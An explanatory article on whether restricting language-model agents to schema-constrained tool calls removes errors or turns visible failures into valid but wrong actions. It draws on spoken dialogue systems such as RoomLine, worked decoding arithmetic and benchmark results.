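# Does restricting a language model to structured actions remove errors or relocate them?

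## Structured actions, spoken dialogue systems and two kinds of failure to understand

A large language model is a program that generates text, so a second program has to read that text and carry out any action, such as booking a room or refunding an order. That program needs the right field names in the right format every time, so developers often restrict a model that acts for a user (an "agent") to structured actions. A structured action is an output, drawn from a defined set, that a program can execute directly, such as a named tool call with typed arguments. An output constraint is any mechanism that stops the model from emitting anything outside that set.

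An output constraint limits what a model can produce, but its effect on upstream errors is much less obvious. These are errors in hearing, interpreting or remembering the request that occur before the model chooses an action. Engineers faced the same problem long before language models, in telephone systems that took spoken requests and could respond only with actions on a developer's list.

### What a tool call looks like

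Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a documentation page from the company that develops the Claude models, has a simple example. A developer defines a tool called `search_flights` with three arguments. The destination can be any text, the departure date must have the format of a date, and the number of passengers must be a whole number from 1 to 10. Only the destination and the date are compulsory. A definition of this kind is a schema. The user types "Search for flights to Tokyo departing June 1, 2026", and a call that satisfies the schema looks like this:

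```
{"name": "search_flights",
 "input": {"destination": "Tokyo", "departure_date": "2026-06-01"}}
```

The application runs the search, not the model. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for the GPT models, describes a five-step loop. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call. The application runs its own code with the arguments in the call, then sends the result back, and the model writes an answer or makes further calls. In the third step, the code works only from the arguments, and nothing compares them with what the user typed unless the developer adds a check.

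Developers do this partly because programs can execute the output. Anthropic's page describes a booking system that needs the passenger count as a number. Without the strict setting, the model might supply the word "two", or the digit as text, and the booking function would break. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) notes that developers had long dealt with such failures through open-source tools, prompting and retries. Both companies now offer a strict mode on their current models. It uses constrained decoding, which at each step of generation blocks every fragment of text that would break the schema.

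The other reason is that unlisted actions become impossible. In strict mode, the model can only call tools that exist. If a clinic gives its agent no tool for deleting records, then no misreading of a patient's message can produce a deletion. This improves safety by limiting the worst outcome, whatever went wrong earlier, but the size of the benefit depends on how narrow the list is. OpenAI also supports tools that accept free text, including one that runs arbitrary Python code, and a list that includes that tool rules out very little. For ordinary tools, the guide recommends making invalid states impossible to express. For example, a light switch tool with separate "on" and "off" arguments allows a call that sets both to true, which a single argument with two values would prevent.

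None of this checks whether June 1 was the right day. A call with "2026-06-11" has a real tool name and a well-formed date, so it passes. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a schema guarantees that a tool call parses, but a well-formed call can still use the wrong function or the wrong arguments. Such a call is a valid but wrong action, meaning that it satisfies every output constraint but is not what the user asked for.

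### The spoken dialogue pipeline

A spoken dialogue system talks with a user to complete a task, such as finding a train or reserving a table. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace the usual design to GUS, a travel-planning system from 1977. GUS represented the user's task as a frame, a collection of slots. A slot is a detail that an action needs, such as a date, and the slot value is what the system has filled in for it.

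*Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, a doctoral thesis from Carnegie Mellon University (Bohus, 2007), describes how spoken dialogue systems work and how they go wrong. One of its main test systems was RoomLine, which let people reserve campus conference rooms by telephone. One exchange from the thesis shows the stages involved. The system asks how late the caller needs the room, and the caller answers "until two p.m."

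Speech recognition comes first. The recogniser turns the sound into words, and here it loses one and returns "two p.m."

Language understanding then turns the words into data, in this case a time of 2 p.m. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) describes designs in which this stage also picks the user's intent, the kind of thing they want done, from a list. Given "I want to book a hotel room for Monday, 8th", it should extract the intent of booking a hotel and a date slot with the value Monday the 8th.

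After each turn, state tracking adds the new data to the dialogue state, the system's running record of what the user wants. RoomLine had just asked for an end time, so 2 p.m. went into the end-time slot. After a question about the start time, the same words would have filled a different slot. Although the recogniser lost a word, Bohus counts the turn as correctly understood, because his test is whether the final interpretation matches what the caller expressed. A tracker can also keep several candidate values at once. In an example from Deriu and colleagues, the recogniser returns "Italian" with low confidence on two successive turns, and the tracker combines them and rates an Italian restaurant as more likely than it would from the second turn alone.

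The dialogue manager uses the state to choose the next dialogue act, such as requesting a missing value, confirming one, or giving information. In RoomLine, the manager also tracked the state, and its options came from a tree of small components that a developer had written. A component could give information, ask for it, accept it without having asked, or perform an operation such as a database query. The software that ran the tree added some general-purpose moves, such as asking the caller to repeat.

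In the last step, if the manager had selected something to say, other components worded and spoke it, and if it had selected an operation, a program carried it out. RoomLine used such operations to look up free rooms and, once a registered caller had chosen one and keyed in a PIN, to reserve it in the campus calendar.

### How far the precedent carries

The manager could select only from the components and moves that developers had given it. It could not emit a malformed action or make one up, and an output constraint now restricts a language model in the same way. In the restaurant domain that Deriu and colleagues use as an example, the name slot takes any text, the family-friendly slot takes yes or no, and the area slot takes a value from a list such as "riverside" or "city center". A developer could copy these slots into a tool schema almost line by line. When a system of this kind did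 the wrong thing, it generally did so with a permitted action, so the record of its failures shows what an output constraint lets through. According to the survey, errors in a pipeline also spread and grow, because each module depends on the output of the one before it.

The comparison is limited because the older systems restricted their input as well as their actions. Their recognisers had a fixed vocabulary, and their language understanding often relied on hand-written grammars, whereas a language model accepts almost any wording. Bohus wrote in 2007 that speech recognition was the primary source of errors. Agents that read typed text have no speech recogniser, but they still misread requests. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) gave typed restaurant orders to language models that had to answer within a schema. Given the order "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado," one model returned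 an order for two bowls with avocado in both, which passed the schema.

A language-model agent also has more freedom between actions. According to OpenAI, the model can by default call no tool, one tool or several, and it can reply to the user in plain text. It can therefore ask a clarifying question that nobody scripted, whereas in the older systems such a question was one of the listed actions. Developers can remove this freedom with a setting that requires a tool call on every response, which makes the agent more like the old dialogue manager.

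Probably the most important difference is that one model now interprets the request, keeps track of the conversation and chooses the action, with no formal handover between these stages. This removes some of the points where errors used to grow, but it also removes places where failures used to be visible. A pipeline produced a transcript and then a set of slot values, and an empty set clearly showed that something had gone wrong.

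### Misunderstanding and non-understanding

The main distinction in the dialogue literature is based on whether a failure is apparent. In a misunderstanding, the system forms an incorrect interpretation of what the user said. In a non-understanding, it forms no interpretation or rejects the one it has, so the failure is immediately apparent.

Bohus illustrates misunderstanding with a call to RoomLine. The caller says, "I need a reservation for next Thursday," but the recogniser returns "next Tuesday". That is a sensible phrase, so language understanding produces a date, and the date goes into the dialogue state. RoomLine asks what time the caller needs the room, and the recogniser correctly recognises the answer, two to four p.m. RoomLine then reports that it has found rooms for Tuesday afternoon and asks whether the caller would like a small or a large one.

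Every action in that call was valid and would have passed a check on its form. RoomLine was right to ask for the time next, because the booking had a date but no time. The database query contained a real date and pair of times, and the offer described rooms that were free. The caller had no reason to object until RoomLine said "Tuesday", a full exchange after the mistake. If RoomLine had offered the rooms without naming the day, the error might have gone unnoticed until someone arrived for the meeting.

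In a non-understanding, by contrast, the system has no interpretation it can use. In one of Bohus's examples, a caller says "two", the recogniser returns "do you", and language understanding extracts nothing from it. The dialogue manager receives an empty result and can ask again. In another, RoomLine asks whether the caller wants a small room or a large one. The caller says "large" and the recogniser returns "March". Language understanding interprets this as a month, which the dialogue manager cannot use at that point in the conversation. A system can also cause a non-understanding by discarding an interpretation with a low confidence score, which estimates how likely the interpretation is to be correct.

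In the "March" case, the restriction caught an upstream error because the misheard word fell outside what the manager could accept at that point. In another example, RoomLine asks for the caller's name, the caller says "guest user", and the recogniser returns "next Tuesday". The manager did accept a date at that point, so it changed the booking and read out a new list of rooms. A restriction exposes a mishearing only when the misheard value falls outside the permitted set, so it won't catch "Thursday" misheard as "Tuesday" in any system that takes bookings for both days.

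The thesis chapter *Miscommunication and error handling* draws the same distinction for conversation in general. Listeners notice a non-understanding immediately, but may discover a misunderstanding late or not at all. The chapter also notes that either failure can affect only part of an utterance. If a speaker mentions a red building, a listener who misunderstood only the colour might ask how many storeys the blue building has, while one who didn't catch the colour might ask "What colour did you say?" The RoomLine call is a partial misunderstanding because the system had the right intent but one wrong slot value.

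### Four things a constraint can do to an error

We can examine whether a constraint removes errors or relocates them by imagining the same request sent to the same model with and without the constraint, and comparing the results.

| Effect on the error | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Removes it | Malformed or unlisted output | Correct action |
| Leaves it untouched upstream | Wrong action, caused by an earlier mistake | The same wrong action |
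| Turns a visible failure into a valid but wrong action | Output that a program rejects or a person notices | Well-formed action that nobody asked for |
| Adds a new error | Correct output | Wrong action, or no usable one |

The constraint is meant to remove errors. The passenger count arrives as a number, which the program can use. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide to the company's schema feature, says that the model will not omit a required field or invent a value that is not on a fixed list.

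The Thursday call belongs in the second row because restricting RoomLine's actions could not have recovered a word that the recogniser had already lost. The same guide acknowledges that schema-conforming output "can still contain mistakes". One of Li's examples also belongs in the second row, though it could be mistaken for a third-row case. A customer orders a classic burger with pineapple, which the menu does not allow, and the model accepts the order. The schema did not force the model to accept it, because it included a status for orders that need clarification.

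The third row applies only where there was a visible failure to begin with. OpenAI warns that the model will always try to fit the schema, and so can make up content when the input is unrelated to it. Suppose a developer's schema for calendar events has fields for a name, a date and a list of participants, and the model is given a message that mentions no event. Without the constraint, the model might reply that it found none. The calendar program could not parse that reply, and the resulting error would draw attention. With the constraint, the program may instead receive an invented appointment in the correct format. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values in such cases, which again gives it a permitted way to signal that it has not understood.

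Restricting a model to structured actions creates a new error when the model would have handled the request correctly without the restriction. A schema can cause such an error by allowing too few values. Another of Anthropic's sample tools accepts between one and six travellers, so a model that fills in that field for a party of eight must fill it in wrongly. Restrictions can also disrupt generation. OpenAI cautions that a model working under a custom grammar can drift into long or repetitive output that is syntactically valid but has the wrong meaning.

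The first and third rows are easy to confuse because malformed output disappears in both, so a developer who counts only parsing failures will see the same improvement. To tell them apart, the developer has to compare each action with what the user wanted, and a schema does not contain that information.

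## How output constraints work and which errors they remove

A language model generates text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and a program called the decoder picks one and adds it to the text. Constrained decoding doesn't change how the model calculates these probabilities, but it gives the decoder fewer tokens to pick from.

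### From a schema to a list of allowed tokens

When OpenAI launched its version in 2024, it explained that the software first converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are acceptable. It does this once for each schema and stores the result. Then, after every token, it uses the grammar to work out which tokens could come next. OpenAI's example is a schema for an object with a single numeric field called "value". At the start, the allowed tokens include an opening curly brace. Once the output reads `{"val`, the brace is no longer allowed, because the text can only continue with the rest of the field name.

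A token is allowed if at least one acceptable output begins with the text so far plus that token. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that this is awkward to check because a parser, the program that tests text against a grammar, reads whole symbols, while a model's token may contain part of a symbol or span several. For example, the field name `departure_date` may be one symbol in the grammar but three tokens for the model, so the software has to check after each token whether the text could still become an acceptable output.

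The software then masks the other tokens, which means setting their probabilities to zero. What remains no longer adds up to 1, so it renormalises, dividing each remaining probability by their sum. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, gives a formula for both operations, which in simplified notation is:

q(v) = p(v) · 1[v allowed] / Z

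Here p(v) is the model's own probability for token v, and q(v) is the probability the decoder uses instead. 1[v allowed] is 1 if the token is allowed and 0 otherwise. Z is the sum of p over the allowed tokens.

Suppose a model is filling in the passenger count for a flight search, and the user has asked for two seats. The model gives 0.60 to the digit 2, 0.05 to the digit 3 and 0.35 to a quotation mark, which would start the count as text. The schema requires a number, so the mask removes the quotation mark. The remaining probabilities sum to Z = 0.65, and dividing by Z raises the digit 2 to about 0.92 and the digit 3 to about 0.08. The digit 2 is twelve times as likely as the digit 3 both before and after the mask.

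### What the guarantee covers

The user's request affects p(v) because the model has read it, but the mask depends only on the schema and the text generated so far. In the flight example, the mask would be the same if the user had asked for three seats. The mask can therefore guarantee that the count is a whole number within the permitted range, but not that it matches the request.

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) makes a similar distinction. If the software applies the grammar exactly, every finished output conforms to it, but there is no guarantee that the output will be finished or have the right meaning. The guarantees OpenAI and Anthropic currently give developers also cover only form.

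In OpenAI's 2024 tests on complex schemas, training alone brought a new GPT-4o model to 93% conformity, and adding constrained decoding brought it to 100%. OpenAI noted that the output could still fail to match the schema if the model refused an unsafe request or reached the maximum length before finishing. The software developer Willison quotes Ted Sanders, who worked on the feature at OpenAI, as saying that a confused model can get stuck printing technically valid output until it reaches the limit, without ever closing the object. Sanders called such failures rarer but "more catastrophic". They can be detected because an unfinished object does not parse.

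### An ideal constraint

We can see the effect on errors more easily by treating each complete action as a single choice and ignoring individual tokens. Suppose an unconstrained model gives a probability of 0.70 to the right action, 0.18 to all the valid but wrong actions together, and 0.12 to invalid output. An ideal constraint would remove the invalid output and divide the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.88. This would raise the probability of the right action to about 0.795 and that of the valid but wrong actions to about 0.205.

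| Outcome per 1,000 requests | No constraint | Ideal constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Right action | 700 | 795 |
| Valid but wrong action | 180 | 205 |
| Invalid output | 120 | 0 |
| All errors | 300 | 205 |

Total error falls by almost a third, from 0.30 to 0.205, but error that no parser can detect rises from 0.18 to 0.205. Of the 120 invalid outputs, about 95 become the right action and about 25 become a wrong one. In this example, the constraint therefore removes roughly four fifths of the malformed-output errors and relocates the rest.

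How many invalid outputs become correct actions depends on how often the model is right when its output is valid. If it is usually right, most of them do. The rest become valid but wrong actions, as all of them do when the right action isn't on the list of allowed actions.

An ideal constraint cannot increase the total number of errors, because the invalid outputs were already errors. It can still make a system more harmful, since an invalid output may only produce an error message, while a wrong booking may make someone miss a trip. With the numbers above, the constraint increases expected harm if a valid but wrong action is more than about 4.9 times as harmful as an invalid output (0.88/0.18).

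An alternative is to leave the model unconstrained and ask again whenever its output is invalid. This gives the same probability of a right answer. Each attempt is right with probability 0.70 and invalid with probability 0.12, so the total is 0.70 + 0.12 × 0.70 + 0.12² × 0.70 + … = 0.795. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) note in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* that this method, called rejection sampling, reproduces the renormalised probabilities exactly but wastes computation. The example needs only 1.14 attempts on average, but in many structured domains fewer than 1% of attempts are valid, so each usable output takes more than 100 attempts on average.

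Asking again has the practical advantage that the developer can count invalid attempts and set a limit. If the system passes a request to a person after two invalid outputs, then out of 1,000 requests it would get 784 right and 202 wrong, and pass on 14. A mask would not flag those 14 requests, because it prevents the invalid outputs that serve as the warning.

### Masking one token at a time

Real decoders apply the mask to each token separately, and the result can be far from the ideal. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. The grammar accepts 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. The model gives all 32 possible strings the same probability, so an ideal constraint would give each of the 17 accepted strings a probability of 1/17. Token-by-token masking allows both digits at the first step, and the decoder picks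 0 half the time. The mask then allows only zeros, so the probability of 00000 is 1/2.

An ideal constraint divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, here 17/32. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) shows that token-by-token masking instead divides it by the product of the Z values at each step of that output. For a string that starts with 1, Z is 1 at every step, so its probability stays at 1/32. For 00000, Z is 1/2 at each of the last four steps, so its probability grows sixteenfold, from 1/32 to 1/2. Masking therefore favours outputs for which it had to block a lot of the model's probability along the way.

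To avoid this, according to *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), the decoder would have to weight each candidate token by the model's probability of completing a valid output from there. Calculating that exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every valid continuation, which is not feasible for realistic outputs.

The distortion can turn a visible failure into a valid but wrong action. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a code model to call a function in version 2.0 of the PyTorch programming library that calculates the rank of a matrix. The model's first choice, at 57.44%, was `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer offers. Its second choice, at 19.21%, was the correct name, `linalg.matrix_rank`. The mask allowed `matrix` because other function names begin that way. After `matrix_`, the model put 99.59% of its probability on `rank`, but the mask blocked it,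 leaving `power` as the most likely token. The mask thus raised the probability of `matrix_power`, a real function that does something else, from 0.20% to 57.70%.

Without the constraint, the program would most likely have called a missing function and stopped with an error. The same could happen to an agent whose tools have similar names.

Several research groups have built corrections. AdapTrack goes back and may change earlier tokens when the mask blocks most of what the model was likely to write. Parys and colleagues keep a record of dead ends so that later attempts avoid them. Özgü and colleagues train a small additional model to estimate the chance of reaching a valid output from each point, and their method takes at most 1.25 times as long as plain masking. Even a perfect correction would only match the ideal, which still leaves 205 valid but wrong actions in every 1,000.

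Greedy decoding also departs from the ideal by always taking the most probable allowed token instead of sampling according to the probabilities. The same request should then give the same output every time, so repeating it does not help, and a figure such as 0.795 can only describe an average over many requests. If the model's most probable token is allowed at every step, the mask does not change the output.

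Because of these departures from the ideal, a real constraint can increase total errors, which an ideal one cannot do. In *The Constraint Tax* (2026), for example, valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9% while answer accuracy fell.

### Tool calls with and without a schema

*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports measured results that can be compared with the ideal calculation. They come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of whether a model calls the expected function with the expected arguments. Without a schema, the open model Qwen3-8B produced a valid format in 84.5% of cases and a correct call in 52.0%. The last column below applies the ideal calculation to those figures.

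| Qwen3-8B, share of requests | No schema | Schema enforced | Ideal constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.615 |
| Valid but wrong call | 0.325 | 0.425 | 0.385 |
| Invalid format | 0.155 | 0 | 0 |

Total error fell from 0.480 to 0.425, while valid but wrong calls rose from 0.325 to 0.425. The net gain in correct calls was about a third of the number of invalid outputs, compared with about three fifths in the ideal calculation. Token-by-token masking may account for the shortfall, or the model may have mostly produced malformed calls on requests it would have got wrong anyway. Averages can't separate the two explanations. Two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, already produced a valid format every time, and enforcing the schema left their accuracy unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%.

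The difference between the two kinds of error is clearer in the individual calls from the same leaderboard that Dang and Ermon (2026) print in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*. They tested Dream-7B, a diffusion model. Diffusion models fill in several positions of a text at once, so they need a different algorithm to enforce a schema. Without the constraint, the model sometimes answered in prose instead of calling a tool. It also wrote `PerPage` where the tool expected `perPage`, called a function, `todo.complete`, that was not on the list, and misspelt an argument as `ddirected_by`. In each example, the model had selected the right action, and the constraint produced a correct call.

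Accuracy on the test rose from 63.9% to 71.5% with greedy decoding. All the constrained calls fitted the schema, so more than a quarter were valid but wrong, according to the scorer. In one of these, the user asked for an air conditioner to be set to cool mode, and the model also set the fan to high and the temperature to 24 degrees. The schema permitted these values even though the user hadn't mentioned them. Some of the rejected calls wouldn't bother a user, such as one that failed because the model gave a location as "Yosemite National Park, Mariposa, CA" when the reference answer was "Mariposa, CA".

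### Five small models and fourteen tasks

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured form and content separately in five models small enough to run on consumer hardware. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families and had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Each attempted 14 tasks, such as generating a structured record, extracting details from a receipt, or calling functions. Chavan ran every task without a constraint and then with each of two open-source constrained-decoding tools, Outlines and XGrammar.

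Schema validity is the share of outputs that fit the schema. Content accuracy is a score from 0 to 1. For extraction tasks, it measures how many values match the expected ones. For function calls, half the score is for choosing the right functions and half is for including the required arguments.

| Model | Schema validity, no constraint | Schema validity, either tool | Content accuracy, no constraint | Content accuracy, Outlines | Content accuracy, XGrammar |
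|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Every model reached 100% validity with both tools, and content accuracy improved in the four models that had room to improve. The receipt task is the clearest example of a constraint removing an error. Without a constraint, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini extracted the prices correctly but wrote them as text, either in quotation marks or with a dollar sign, where the schema required numbers. When the mask forced them to write numbers, they wrote the correct ones, and their score for the task rose from 0 to 1. Each task is worth 0.071 of the average, so the receipt task accounts for all of Phi-4-mini's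 improvement.

A different task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search call, with or without a constraint, and scored 0.2 each time. The schema required a list of at least one call, so the search call alone was valid. This omission explains the entire gap between the model's 0.943 under XGrammar and a perfect score.

Chavan suggests a method from Reddy and colleagues might help here. The model first writes an unconstrained draft, then generates the structured output with that draft in its context. This could recover the missing call only if the draft mentioned the email.

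A developer could instead have set the minimum to two calls, but only if they knew in advance that this request needed two. A required call can also lack meaningful content. On the same task, Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar and received full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The scoring checked only that the email had a body, so some of the accuracy figures in the table are probably too high.

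This is a very small study, with 210 runs. Chavan designed the tasks by hand and ran each once per model and method, with greedy decoding. The Llama models' rise from 78.6% to 100% validity comes from three tasks. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the largest produced no malformed output even without a constraint. The averages are therefore weak evidence about larger models. The individual failures are more useful because they show what a mask can and can't repair.

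### Stricter rules and working programs

Developers can sometimes build more of their requirements into the constraint. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps with programs in TypeScript, whose compiler rejects code that uses the wrong type of data, for example by passing a number to a function that takes text. An ordinary grammar can't express type rules, because whether code is acceptable depends on what the program declared earlier.

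The researchers built a checker that decides whether an unfinished program can still be completed with correct types. In one example, a program is about to pass a numeric variable, `num`, to a function that needs text. The checker blocks the tokens that would pass the number unchanged and allows `num.toString()`, which converts it to text. The decoder picks a token, checks it, and picks again if the checker rejects it, instead of calculating a full mask. With the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, the checker accepted the first pick 99.4% of the time.

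They tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Both consist of short programming problems with tests that run the finished program. When the models wrote programs from a description, the constraint reduced compilation errors by an average of 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. A perfect constraint on syntax alone would have reduced them by only 9.0% and 4.9%, because nearly all of them were type errors.

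The number of programs that passed their tests rose much less. The average relative increase was 3.5% for programs written from a description and 5.0% for programs translated from Python. For Gemma 2 27B on HumanEval, the pass rate rose from 69.5% to 71.2%.

Part of the reason is that most programs compiled without the constraint. Gemma 2 27B's programs failed to compile only 15 times in 636 attempts at HumanEval. The other part is that many of the repaired programs still failed their tests, especially those from the weakest model. Across both benchmarks, the constraint reduced the number of Gemma 2 2B programs that failed to compile by 99, but judging by the model's pass rates, only about 15 more programs worked. For Gemma 2 27B, 17 of the 26 programs that needed the constraint to compile were also correct, as were 15 of 21 for Qwen2.5 32B. This fits the ideal calculation, which predicts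 that a constraint removes more errors and relocates fewer when a model is usually right than when it is usually wrong.

The gain was far larger, at 37.0%, when the researchers gave the models a program that did not compile and asked for a working version. Every one of those programs contained the fault that the constraint targets. Some compilation errors remained because a program has correct types only if the model finishes it. For example, CodeLlama 34B began to write code that sorted a number, which TypeScript does not allow. The checker blocked this, so the model wrote a text conversion instead and kept adding conversions until it ran out of space.

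A program that compiles but does the wrong thing is like a valid but wrong action. Mündler and colleagues could count such programs because each problem came with tests that contained the expected results. A room-booking agent has no such test for the date of a meeting, since only the caller knows which day is right.

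## Errors that the constraint itself adds

A constraint can also lead a model to a wrong answer where it would otherwise have given the right one. But Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking never lowers the probability of the right answer if the schema permits that answer and the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. This is because the decoder divides that probability by the product of the Z values, which is at most 1.

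An added error must therefore have another source. The mask may block a right answer because of its form, for example when the model would have reasoned in prose before answering. Or the developer may have changed something else along with the decoder, such as the prompt or the field names.

### Answering before reasoning

A language model works out many answers by writing down the steps, because each new token depends on the text before it. A schema with only an answer field leaves no room for those steps. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, measured the effect on 100 hard competition maths problems. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, solved 56.3% when it could reason freely and 17.0% when the prompt asked for JSON with nothing but the answer. When the JSON also had a field for reasoning, it solved 58.7%. Fan requested the format in the prompt without masking any tokens, so the missing steps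 are enough to explain the loss.

Tool calls can have the same effect. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the competition problems in free text, but 10% when a setting forced it to answer through a function call. Its median output fell from 752 tokens to 328 because it wrote the arguments without reasoning first. An agent that has to turn "the Thursday after next" into a date for a booking may have the same difficulty, though to a lesser degree, since most bookings need less reasoning than a competition problem.

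A mask can also cut off reasoning that the model would have written by default. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x, using a schema with a single answer field. The constrained model answered 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. For the first token, the model had put most of its probability on conversational openings such as "Ok", but the mask forced a curly brace.

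Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion at each step as log(1/Z), where Z is the total probability the model gives to the permitted tokens. A step adds about 0.01 when Z is 0.99 and about 4.6 when Z is 0.01. After several steps with low Z, the model is continuing a text that it would almost never have written, which can make its prediction for the answer worse. In the example, the model gave 27 a probability of 0.46, but when it had first written an unconstrained draft, it gave 14 a probability of nearly 1.

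A schema that requires an answer can make a model invent one when it should give none. *PhantomFill* (2026) tested models on inputs that contained no evidence for the requested fields. When the schema made those fields compulsory and offered no way to decline, nine open models invented values in 60% to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet did so in 90%. A prompt instruction meant to prevent this made no difference for four of six models.

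### Small models with and without a schema

*The Constraint Tax* compares five output conditions on generated problems with known answers, such as two-step arithmetic or working out who holds a key after two swaps. Three conditions allowed ordinary text, one requested JSON in the prompt, and one enforced a schema with only an answer field. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters attempted 1,000 problems in each condition. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote 200 calendar tool calls with the format requested in the prompt and 200 with it enforced.

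| Share of outputs | JSON requested in prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks: fits the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Main tasks: right answer in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Main tasks: right answer in usable form | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Calendar: fits the schema | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Calendar: right tool call | 91.5% | 48.0% |

On the main tasks, most of the correct answers lost under the constraint had been in a form that a program could not use. In arithmetic, for example, the models gave the right number 32.2% of the time without the constraint, but gave it in usable form only 3.3% of the time. Enforcing the schema raised the share of right answers in usable form to only 5.3%. It fixed the form of the other outputs, but most of those that had contained the right number no longer did.

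The average rate of usable right answers fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, but the effect varied widely between models. The two Qwen models lost 6.1 and 12.6 percentage points. The averages imply that the third model, SmolLM2-1.7B, rose from about 3% to 19%. It had more to gain because it seldom produced usable right answers without the constraint. Chavan's small models also improved under constraint.

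The calendar result is harder to explain, because all the unconstrained calls already fitted the schema, so a mask that blocked only violations should have changed almost nothing. When asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the constrained model produced a valid call with the right date, time, attendee and topic, but set the duration to 180 minutes. A wrong duration was the only fault in 102 of the 104 failed calls.

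Something else probably differed between the two conditions. For instance, some decoders require a particular field order or spacing that the schema does not. Elsewhere in the study, changing the serving program changed SmolLM2's accuracy under the same schema. Nearly all the errors here were in a single number, so a software quirk of this kind seems more likely than a general loss of ability. A developer could still run into the same problem, but results from one 1.5-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about constraints in general.

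### Field names as instructions

The decoder writes each field's name into the output before the model fills in the value, so the name is part of the text the model continues. Le tested whether this matters by changing only the name of a reasoning field, from the neutral "steps" to "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps".

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the longer name raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81.27% to 89.08% but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 60.50% to 48.45%. Five of the seven models improved and two got worse. On the harder Math500 problems, five of the seven effects were too small to distinguish from chance, and the other two were drops in accuracy.

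In this comparison, the prompt still called the field "steps" while the decoder forced the longer name, and that mismatch may have caused some of the harm. When both used the longer name, Llama-3.2-3B reached 68.46%, and six of the seven models did better on GSM8K than when both used the neutral name. A developer who renames an argument in a tool schema should therefore update the prompt and test the agent again, even if the permitted values have not changed.

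### Schemas that providers reject

A provider's structured-output mode can also fail before the model writes anything. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from 35 PDF documents. Across all 210 combinations of model and document, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% with the schema in the prompt to 37% with the provider's structured-output mode.

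Most of the fall came from one schema. With the schema for résumés in the prompt, the models produced valid output in 26 of 42 attempts, but all three providers rejected the schema in structured mode. Structured modes support only some features of the schema language, and providers may refuse a schema that is too large or complex. Such a rejection is at least visible, and a developer will usually discover it before any user does. Neither method produced any valid output for a financial schema with 369 fields.

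The effect on accuracy was mixed. GPT-5 extracted 86.9% of the fields in credit agreements correctly with the prompt alone and 70.0% in structured mode. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following the grammar may take attention away from the document. But the difference is only 22 fields across ten documents, and an invalid output scores zero on every field, so two failed documents could account for it. On research papers, structured mode raised accuracy from 0% to 32.3% for GPT-5 and from 6.2% to 51.0% for GPT-5.2.

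### Whether the prompt or the mask is to blame

Asking for JSON and enforcing it are separate steps, and researchers disagree about which one lowers accuracy. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on maths, science and logic problems, using the same prompts with and without a mask to enforce the format. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Structured answers were usually shorter than free-form ones, and the models most often went from a right answer to a wrong one when the length changed most.

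Reddy and colleagues made a similar comparison on Math500 and reached the opposite conclusion. Their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, solved 76.0% of the problems with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt described the schema, and 47.6% when the decoder enforced it. Across six models, enforcing the schema lowered accuracy by 9 to 28 percentage points beyond the effect of describing it in the prompt.

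The choice of task explains part of the gap. Lee and colleagues also found a larger effect from the mask on maths problems in JSON, where it increased Qwen3-8B's loss from 9.1 to 15.6 points. The two studies used different models and software too, and neither shows how much each difference contributed.

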